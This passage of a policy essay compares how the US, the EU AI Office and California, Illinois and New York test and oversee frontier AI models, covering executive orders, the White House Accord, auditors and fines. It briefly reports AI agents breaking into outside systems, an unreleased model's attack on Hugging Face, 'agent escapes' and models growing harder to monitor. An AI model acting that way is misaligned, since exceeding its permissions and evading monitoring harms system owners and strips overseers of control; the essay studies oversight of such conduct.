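PPC Land reported that an earlier draft, from May, allowed a 90-day review. According to a consultant it cited, Trump delayed signing after objections from industry figures, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The 30 days in the later version may be enough to run existing hacking tests, but they leave much less time than 90 days would to design a new test for an unexpected ability or confirm that the developer has fixed a fault.

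### Whether access is really voluntary

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Yet in the same month, the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after saying the company had dealt with the government's concerns.

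These facts are compatible because the ban on licensing is narrow. It stops officials from using this order to claim a licensing power, but another clause preserves the authority their departments have under other laws. The June block was also more like a product recall than a licence, since Anthropic's models were already in use and later returned to the market.

The closest thing to approval before release was the White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. This would mean the review controlled who could see a model and when, but not that the companies needed permission to sell it.

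A developer that saw Anthropic lose three weeks of business may reasonably decide that refusing the government early access is risky. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, an article on the German technology site heise online, called the companies "voluntold". That describes the pressure on them well, but there is no public record of the government punishing a company after it declined to take part.

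Secrecy makes the practice hard to judge. Officials finished the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The tests are classified, which keeps hackers from learning what the government looks for but also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies equally.

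A formal licensing law would restrict officials as well as companies. A company applying to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a reactor licence can read the rules, knows roughly how long a decision will take and can argue its case at a hearing. An AI developer facing an informal request has much less protection. The government can also give way more easily to a company it favours, because it has not published a standard for judging the decision.

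Officials have left CAISI out of other work as well. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities that closely resembles the clearinghouse in the order. According to NDTV, the Commerce Department took part but CAISI did not. SC Media reported that the White House had emphasised CAISI's role in evaluating frontier models, but it had not given CAISI a matching role in the order or in Gold Eagle.

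### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Trump and six technology companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is one page long and seems to have no legal force.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes several layers of checks. Internal controls should monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons, and should stop models from entering systems without permission. A team inside each company makes sure the controls work, and an outside auditor and a board committee provide further checks.

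The Accord became more specific on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates the White House announced.

| Company's commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
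| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance (an aim) | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make it easier to check whether a company has done what it promised, but not whether it has done the work well. A company can hire an auditor in December and still give the auditor little to examine. Companies can also limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. The market for private auditors is young, and the companies would choose and pay their own auditors.

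In November OpenAI named four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and connected their work to the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It promised them access to source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work required it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. In August METR could not investigate whether training caused the attack on Hugging Face, so the new terms correct one of the main limits on its earlier work.

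OpenAI announced this the same week California sued it over what the state called 80 loss-of-control incidents. The company was already under strong pressure to admit outsiders, so the Accord only partly explains the announcement.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked in the AP story what role government testing has if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. The government could check those evaluators by repeating a sample of their tests. CAISI would be the obvious body to do this, but it would need secure access to the models and more money.

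### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force on social media on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Three other officials lead it with him:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
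- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring

The four leaders report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice-president and the defence secretary as members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. None of the four leaders is from the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of.

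The White House did not initially publish details of the Force's powers, but journalists obtained its charter. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report would be due at the start of February 2027 if the period began on the day of the announcement. Its subjects include biological threats, the water supply, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do.

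The Force's job includes reviewing how the government learns about break-ins, hacks and other AI incidents. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force will recommend ways to improve the federal response "under existing authorities". UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* says it may consider a law requiring AI companies to report break-ins and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

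The agencies have already done some of the groundwork for a reporting duty. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a control incident as an event in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that breach the operator's limits. This includes some events outside cybersecurity, such as an unauthorised payment. A separate category covers near misses.

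This definition would include the attack on Hugging Face, which a California official said had not met the threshold in the state's reporting law. It would exclude cases where an outsider tricked an agent into causing the damage, because the agencies treat such actions as instructed. A reporting law would need to cover both kinds of incident, since the owner of a damaged system needs a warning regardless of who was at fault.

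### A committee that depends on other agencies

Trump has assigned the Force to coordinate federal AI efforts. Other agencies have the staff, money and legal powers, so the arrangement seems to separate priority-setting from operations. But no published account describes the Force as having its own budget or control over other agencies' budgets, so it can do only part of the priority-setting.

Suppose the Force concluded that the government was testing AI models too much for hacking and too little for help with biological weapons. It could not reassign the NSA's testers. Someone would have to change the order's definition of a covered frontier model, which considers only cyber capabilities, and Congress might have to give CAISI or another agency more money. The Force could recommend these changes, but it would have to rely mainly on persuading the president to get them made.

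That may be enough while the president is interested. The Force reports directly to him, and its leaders can use their own agencies' powers. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate a company for misleading consumers, and Kupor can make it easier to hire technical staff. But those powers belong to the agencies and have legal limits. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the documents released by early October that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. By December its task force was discussing dates with the companies, which could still refuse.

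The Force resembles PHEMCE, the medical countermeasures committee, which also ranked needs without controlling the budget and which stopped meeting for years after a reorganisation. All four leaders of the Force have other demanding jobs. They can probably produce one report by a fixed deadline, but a continuing programme would need staff whose main job was to compare risks and check whether agencies had acted on the recommendations.

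The deadlines would also limit a report finished at the beginning of February. The Accord's auditors may not start work until the end of December, and the companies' boards have until the end of January to review compliance. The report could list which companies had hired an auditor, but it would have little evidence about whether the audits had found or prevented anything.

Appointing the intelligence director as chair has benefits. Clayton can see classified information about foreign models and cyberattacks, and he already oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. He also has regulatory experience from the SEC. He expects rules for AI to develop through discussion with companies, as banks and regulators developed models for managing risk. This comparison has a major weakness, because the SEC and the Federal Reserve can inspect firms and punish them when discussion fails.

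Intelligence officials are used to working in secret, and that may affect which risks get attention. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Force's reported charter does include civil liberties. But a model that can attack a power grid will fit more naturally into the chair's daily briefings than one that discriminates when screening job applicants.

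The Force is also instructed both to promote AI and to oversee it. Trump told it to ensure that America continues to lead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the risk of not being first was high. If a test reveals a problem that would take two months to fix, the Force has reasons both to wait for the fix and to want the model released now. The harm from waiting is easier to see than the harm from releasing early, because a Chinese company may publish a better model in those two months.

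A serious accident could damage American leadership too, so the two aims do not always conflict. They conflict most over uncertain, distant risks, where independent advice is most useful. The Minerals Management Service had a similar problem when one director was responsible for both oil leasing and drilling safety.

CAISI could provide some of that independent advice, but two former officials told AP in November that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That hope is reasonable for a body with $10 million and no permanent director, but an informal reporting line makes it hard for Congress to know whom to question when a report fails to appear.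 A published reporting line would give the centre the same access to the president while reducing this problem.

### The case for a light structure

The administration argues that heavy regulation would slow American companies and help China. The June order says the country leads in AI partly because it refuses to burden the industry with rules, and proposes working with companies to improve security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents stronger cyber-defence and American leadership as parts of the same policy.

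Speed is a better argument for executive action than the fear of regulation, because whether that fear is justified depends on what a regulation requires. Trump signed the order in June, officials finished the testing framework in August, and three agencies published guidance on runaway agents three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Congress rarely works that fast. An order is also easy to correct, which is useful when nobody knows what a good test will look like in two years.

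The government can also start small and use people it already employs. The NSA already had hacking experts to carry out the order, while a new regulator might have had to recruit them. Companies may also share more with testers who cannot punish them, as with UK AISI.

### What an executive order can undo

The main weakness of this approach is that a president can end it as quickly as he set it up. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, including its requirement to share safety test results, then revived part of the idea 17 months later. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, welcomed the new policy but said the administration was having to redo something it had "hastily dismantled", according to the Eastern Mirror. He called parts of the new order a rehash of the 2023 one.

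The reversal had some benefits, because the new order is more precise about cyber-attacks and created a way to share models with people who defend important systems. But it replaced a legal duty with a voluntary arrangement. Also, for more than a year, while models were improving quickly, the government had neither the old reporting duty nor the new framework.

Rapid changes also make it harder to keep skilled people. A government can write another order in a few weeks, but it may take years to find specialists who can test a frontier model and whom companies trust with their secrets. CAISI has had three names in three years and has recently lost directors and staff. The dismissals from the Cyber Safety Review Board caused a similar loss of experience.

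Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Several influential Republican senators learned of the plan only when Trump announced it, according to Politico. That will not help if the Force recommends a compulsory reporting law, which only Congress can pass. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the public should not have to trust institutions about the safety of AI systems without evidence it can verify. Putting CAISI into law would not by itself meet that objection, because a permanent centre could also keep its results secret.

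A system based on presidential orders is also risky for companies, because a new president could abolish the 30-day limit, share test results more widely or use existing powers to block more models. Some industry leaders have asked for federal regulation, which Trump has ruled out. A law would take away some of companies' freedom, but it would let them plan beyond the next election.

The September order on "super intelligence" applied to official documents but not to statutes, which a president cannot change alone. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* therefore still uses "artificial intelligence" and defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to The Tribune's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI*, Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. No statute protects CAISI's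 name or work.

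## The EU AI Office: rules, testing and enforcement in one body

The EU AI Office helps write the rules for general-purpose AI models, tests the models and enforces the rules against their developers. Britain and the United States divide these jobs among different bodies or leave them undone. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand the kind of access that UK AISI and CAISI have to ask for.

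### A part of the Commission

The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, traces it to a Commission decision of 24 January 2024. Under the AI Act's definition, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the Office is "the Commission's function" of supervising AI and any reference to it means the Commission, so it has no legal identity of its own.

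The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. Lucilla Sioli, a Commission official, became its first director in 2024. Henna Virkkunen is the commissioner responsible, and the commissioners decide major matters such as fines together.

In 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI Safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission lists five other units, of which one handles regulation and compliance and the rest work on research, innovation, health and socially useful applications.

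Senior technical posts have been hard to fill. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the safety unit had no head and the Office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. The Commission eventually gave that job to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to Verdict's August 2026 article *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

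### The rules and the choice of priorities

The AI Act puts heavier duties on developers whose models took more computing power to train. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Act presumes that a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

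Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer whose model poses a systemic risk must also deal with dangers such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It must send the Office its safety framework and report serious incidents.

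A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. The Commission promised signatories more trust and fewer requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

| Function | Article of the AI Act | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Codes of practice | 56 | Developers choose whether to sign |
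| Information requests | 91 | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation | 92 | The Office must first consult the AI Board |
| Corrective measures | 93 | The law limits the grounds for acting |
| Fines | 101 | The Court of Justice can change or cancel a fine |

The Commission has wide freedom to set priorities within these rules. It decides which companies to question first and whether to spend more testing time on hacking or on biology. It is also reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold, which could change how many developers have the heavier duties. The staff who advise on these choices work in the same office as those who carry them out, so the EU has not separated priority-setting from operations in its organisational structure.

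The Office partly separates testing from punishment. When the Commission announced the Office's structure, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the compliance unit would contribute to investigations and sanctions, while a different unit would handle safety. Both units report to the same director.

### The panel, the Board and national authorities

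A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office on risks and testing methods, according to the European Commission. Its strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, or 31 people if the panel is full. This rule protects developers from one expert's mistaken alarm, but it could also delay a warning when the evidence is new and most members have not seen it.

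The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation. In November 2026 the Board adopted rules under which it will elect its own chair for a two-year term (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Ireland, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, chaired the meeting at which the Board adopted them.

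National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products that companies build with models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office instead supervises a system if the same company made both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. For example, the Office supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, but a national authority normally supervises a hospital tool that another company builds on OpenAI's model. That authority can ask the Office to get information about the model from OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

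### From an alert to a fine

Suppose members of the panel suspect that a model already on sale in Europe can help criminals break into hospital networks. The European Commission's online edition of the AI Act sets out the steps that could follow.

1. **The alert.** Under Article 90, the panel sends the Office a qualified alert with the facts and its reasons. The Office informs the AI Board before it uses its powers.
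2. **The request for information.** Under Article 91, the Commission asks the developer for documents, such as its test results and risk assessments. It sets a deadline, and the developer has to answer.
3. **The evaluation.** Under Article 92, the Office consults the Board and then tests the model, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it.
4. **The measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case.
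5. **The fine.** Under Article 101, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and hears its defence. It can then impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is €15 million for developers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with €100 million could still be fined the full €15 million. Even if a model is dangerous, the Commission can fine its developer only if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules or failed to comply with a request.

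*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. Evaluators can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). They can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what they were testing. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings.

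The Commission can ask questions without waiting for an alert. In urgent cases, if there is initial evidence of a breach, it can also order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Without this power, a model could spread widely while the legal process was under way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In some, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

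Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, noted that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, companies can decline to answer such requests. But Article 91 requires model developers to supply what the Commission asks for. In October, Virkkunen described the requests sent to several Chinese companies as binding. She also named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

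On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

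The companies had been more forthcoming about the best-known cases. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reported in July that both had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. But a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, as with the Australian Medicare portal. The Office has other sources. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous tool for whistleblowers and a complaints channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who saw a suspicious log could use the whistleblower tool without the employer's knowledge.

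The Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine or a model recall.

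The companies can plausibly argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about this. The Act exempts some research and testing before a product goes on the market, and most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI had not released. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks, including those from development. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

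Timing may also be a problem, because the developers' duties began in August 2025 but the Commission's enforcement powers began only after the July attack. If a court ruled out fines for earlier conduct, the Commission would have to base any fines on what the developers did afterwards, such as how completely they reported.

### What the Office gains by combining its functions

People who test models know which documents a developer should have. If a company claims that its safeguards stop hacking, a tester can tell the Office's lawyers to ask for records of both failed and successful attempts. The answers can then guide the next test. If testing and enforcement were in separate bodies, the tester would have to explain the technical problem to another organisation, which might need its own experts to check it.

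Legal power also makes a request for access harder to refuse. Unlike UK AISI, the EU can fine a company that withholds a model, even if the model later turns out to be safe. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system might hurt a company more than a fine would.

Christoph gives another argument for central enforcement. One office can treat every model developer alike, whereas European data protection law relies on 27 national authorities, some of which have enforced it slowly or inconsistently. This is a good case for a single EU regulator, but not for having the same body also test models and promote the industry.

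He compares the Office with the Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, and then against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases produced a fine in the first year, but platforms began to take the law more seriously. Those staff had experience from competition cases and outnumbered the AI Office's staff, so the AI Office may find it harder to create the same pressure.

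The benefit of shared expertise also depends on having enough experts. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building secure environments where it could test advanced models itself. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the safety unit has now. In an open letter it helped organise in November, signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

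Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but the best-qualified ones often work with the developers. Before appointing an evaluator, the Commission has to consider any contracts the evaluator has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and the three other evaluators that OpenAI named in November 2026, for example, have agreements with OpenAI. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between more experienced evaluators and more independent ones.

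### Promoting European AI and negotiating with Washington

The Office has to promote the AI industry as well as regulate it. According to EUbusiness, its innovation unit tracks investment, helps companies adopt AI and supports AI Factories, which give researchers and companies access to powerful computers. The Board's November meeting covered market surveillance and ways to help European AI products grow. This dual role gives the Office the same multitask problem as the Minerals Management Service.

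The conflict takes an unusual form in Europe because most frontier developers are American. A regulator that wants European AI to succeed has a reason to be lenient with a company such as Mistral and strict with its American competitors. Even if the Office treated them equally, an American company could cite the Office's promotional work as evidence of bias.

Trade politics, by contrast, gives the Commission a reason to hold back on enforcement. The Commission negotiates trade agreements for the EU, and President Trump has accused it of using technology laws to target American companies. If the safety unit found a serious fault in an OpenAI model during tariff talks, the commissioners might delay a recall to avoid retaliation. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the delay was due to trade or weak evidence.

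No public evidence shows that the Commission has dropped an AI case for this reason. It fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under a different digital law, so it is willing to punish an American company in a tense period. The delay until January that Bloomberg mentioned could have an ordinary explanation, since the companies' replies were only days old.

### The Meroni doctrine and an independent regulator

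Moving the Office into an independent agency would partly separate its testers from the trade negotiators. But EU law, under the Meroni doctrine, limits how much discretion an institution can give to an outside agency.

In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two organisations in Brussels run a scheme that charged steel companies to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment and won. The Court of Justice ruled in 1958 that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not wide discretion over economic policy. The Court reasoned that delegating such discretion would transfer political responsibility to people the treaties had not given it to.

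The Court has since applied the doctrine less strictly. In 2014 it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's emergency power to restrict short-selling, a way to bet that a price will fall. The Authority could use the power only under detailed conditions, and courts could review its decisions. The Authority also supervises credit rating agencies and can fine them.

An AI agency could probably test models, demand documents and fine a developer that refused access, because a refusal is easy to establish. Letting it order a recall would be legally riskier. Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" but sets no measurable limit, so whoever decides must judge how much danger Europeans should accept in return for a useful model. Lawmakers would have to write more precise criteria or let the Commission make the final decision.

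In practice, the doctrine favours something close to separating priority-setting from operations. Political institutions make the broad choices themselves, and an agency does work they have defined. However, AI testing is still hard to define precisely enough for this arrangement.

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. That body would mainly have supported and coordinated national authorities. The final law kept the Office inside the Commission but gave it more power over developers than Parliament had proposed.

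The European Medicines Agency is a more useful model. Its experts assess new medicines, and the Commission grants or refuses the licence. An AI agency could test AI models and publish its recommendations, but leave decisions on recalls and large fines to the commissioners. The commissioners could still reject a recommendation for trade reasons, but they would have to do so in public. This would require a new law and a reorganisation that might drive away some of the 40 or so safety staff, just as the Office has begun its first cases.

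A smaller reform could protect the investigators without moving them. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, is part of the Commission, but its director-general may not legally take instructions from anyone about its investigations. The EU could give the head of the AI Safety unit the same protection and a separate budget for testing. The commissioners would still decide whether to recall a model, but they could not lawfully tell the unit to stop testing it during a trade dispute.

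## State laws that leave testing to private evaluators

California and Illinois leave more oversight work to private bodies than the European Commission does. The Commission can hire outside experts to test a model, but it decides when to test and what to do about the result. In each state, the legislature names the dangers to address, a state office receives reports, and private firms or non-profits examine the developers. This separates priority-setting from operations by moving most operations out of government.

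California, Illinois and New York all regulate developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. All three states address catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The states differ most in how they check what developers tell them.

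### California: disclosure first, evaluators later

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly committee noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers must also publish a report with each new model that states how much third-party evaluators were involved, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by reporting that.

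Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They also send Cal OES a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to its website. The law restricts these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, according to the text on CounselStack.

The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), criticised the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance and expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and twelve co-authors are more favourable in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. As they describe it, the state trusts companies to design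 their own safety practices, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

But the Carnegie report also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state still had to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. These had become practical problems, because in the law's first year models had found unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. According to both accounts, the state has been better at collecting companies' claims than at checking them.

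Two more California laws, both from September 2026, begin to fill the gap. SB 813 allows the state to officially recognise independent verification organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's administrative departments, to publish the criteria for recognition by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications, benchmarks and methods. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity or misleading reports. The law sets no date for recognising the first organisation.

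Developers do not have to hire a recognised organisation. If one does, it pays the market rate, and the law gives the organisation no right to see anything the developer withholds. The organisation reports annually to the agency and the legislature, but only on its methods, governance, funding and any changes to its application, and it does not have to tell them whether a particular model was safe.

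Earlier versions were more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the attorney general would originally have chosen private bodies to certify models. A developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate in its defense, and the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards, according to a second California State Assembly analysis.

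The final law dropped the commission and the presumption. A court may consider an audit but does not have to accept its conclusion. Developers therefore have one less reason to look for the most lenient certifier, but they also lose their main reason to volunteer for an audit.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, they must join a public register before selling or conducting an audit of a company's AI controls under state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years and to state what they could not examine. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor gives its report to the company that paid for it.

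### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Illinois became the first state to make developers hire an auditor when the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to adopt a safety framework from 1 January 2028. An independent auditor must then check every year whether they have complied.

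The auditor has the right to see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. METR had no such right when it examined OpenAI's agents in August 2026. But the company can require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for the auditor to defend a disputed finding months later.

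Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may keep its redactions. Officials could therefore learn that a developer had departed from its framework without seeing the details they would need to judge how dangerous the departure was.

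No Illinois office recognises auditors. The Act requires auditors to be competent, have experience with experts in frontier safety, and work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards, but the developer decides who meets these requirements. Such standards exist for company accounts but are still at an early stage for frontier AI, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

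### New York: an office that developers pay for

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law creates an office with rulemaking power in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to publish a framework, as California does, and to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require an annual audit.

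Large developers share the cost of running the office. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation. It is unusual for a financial regulator to oversee AI safety, but its staff are used to supervising firms that know their own business better than the government does.

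| | California | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Every year from 2028 | Not required |
| Recognises evaluators | Government Operations Agency | No office | No office |
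| Pays the evaluator | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it hires one |
| Evaluator's access | By agreement | All material reasonably necessary | By agreement |
| Enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The shorter deadlines in Illinois and New York will help only with incidents that meet the states' definition of a critical safety incident. Both states copied that definition from California, so they would probably exclude the Hugging Face attack, as a California official did.

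### Developers keep much of the priority-setting

The state legislatures chose the broad dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes such as cyber-attacks committed without human supervision, and escape from human control. Developers make most of the detailed choices.

Suppose one company's framework treats a model as dangerous in biology only if it can guide a beginner through an entire project. A competitor's framework sets a lower threshold, which a model meets if it noticeably improves an expert's plan. Both companies then release equally dangerous models that help experts but not beginners. An Illinois auditor could find that the first company had followed its framework and that the second, which had promised more, had broken its own.

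An auditor can criticise a company's internal controls, but the Act does not require an assessment of whether the thresholds are low enough. None of the three states has a testing budget to divide between biology and hacking. The laws therefore separate the legislature's general priorities from private operations, but let the companies being examined set the more specific priorities. If the government ordered its own tests, ministers or an agency would set those priorities.

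### Boeing and delegated certification

American aviation has relied on private delegates for decades. A new airliner needs thousands of safety findings, and the FAA has never had enough staff to make them all. It lets a manufacturer choose employees, whom the manufacturer still pays, to make some findings on the FAA's behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in this system, supervised by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff.

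Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development.

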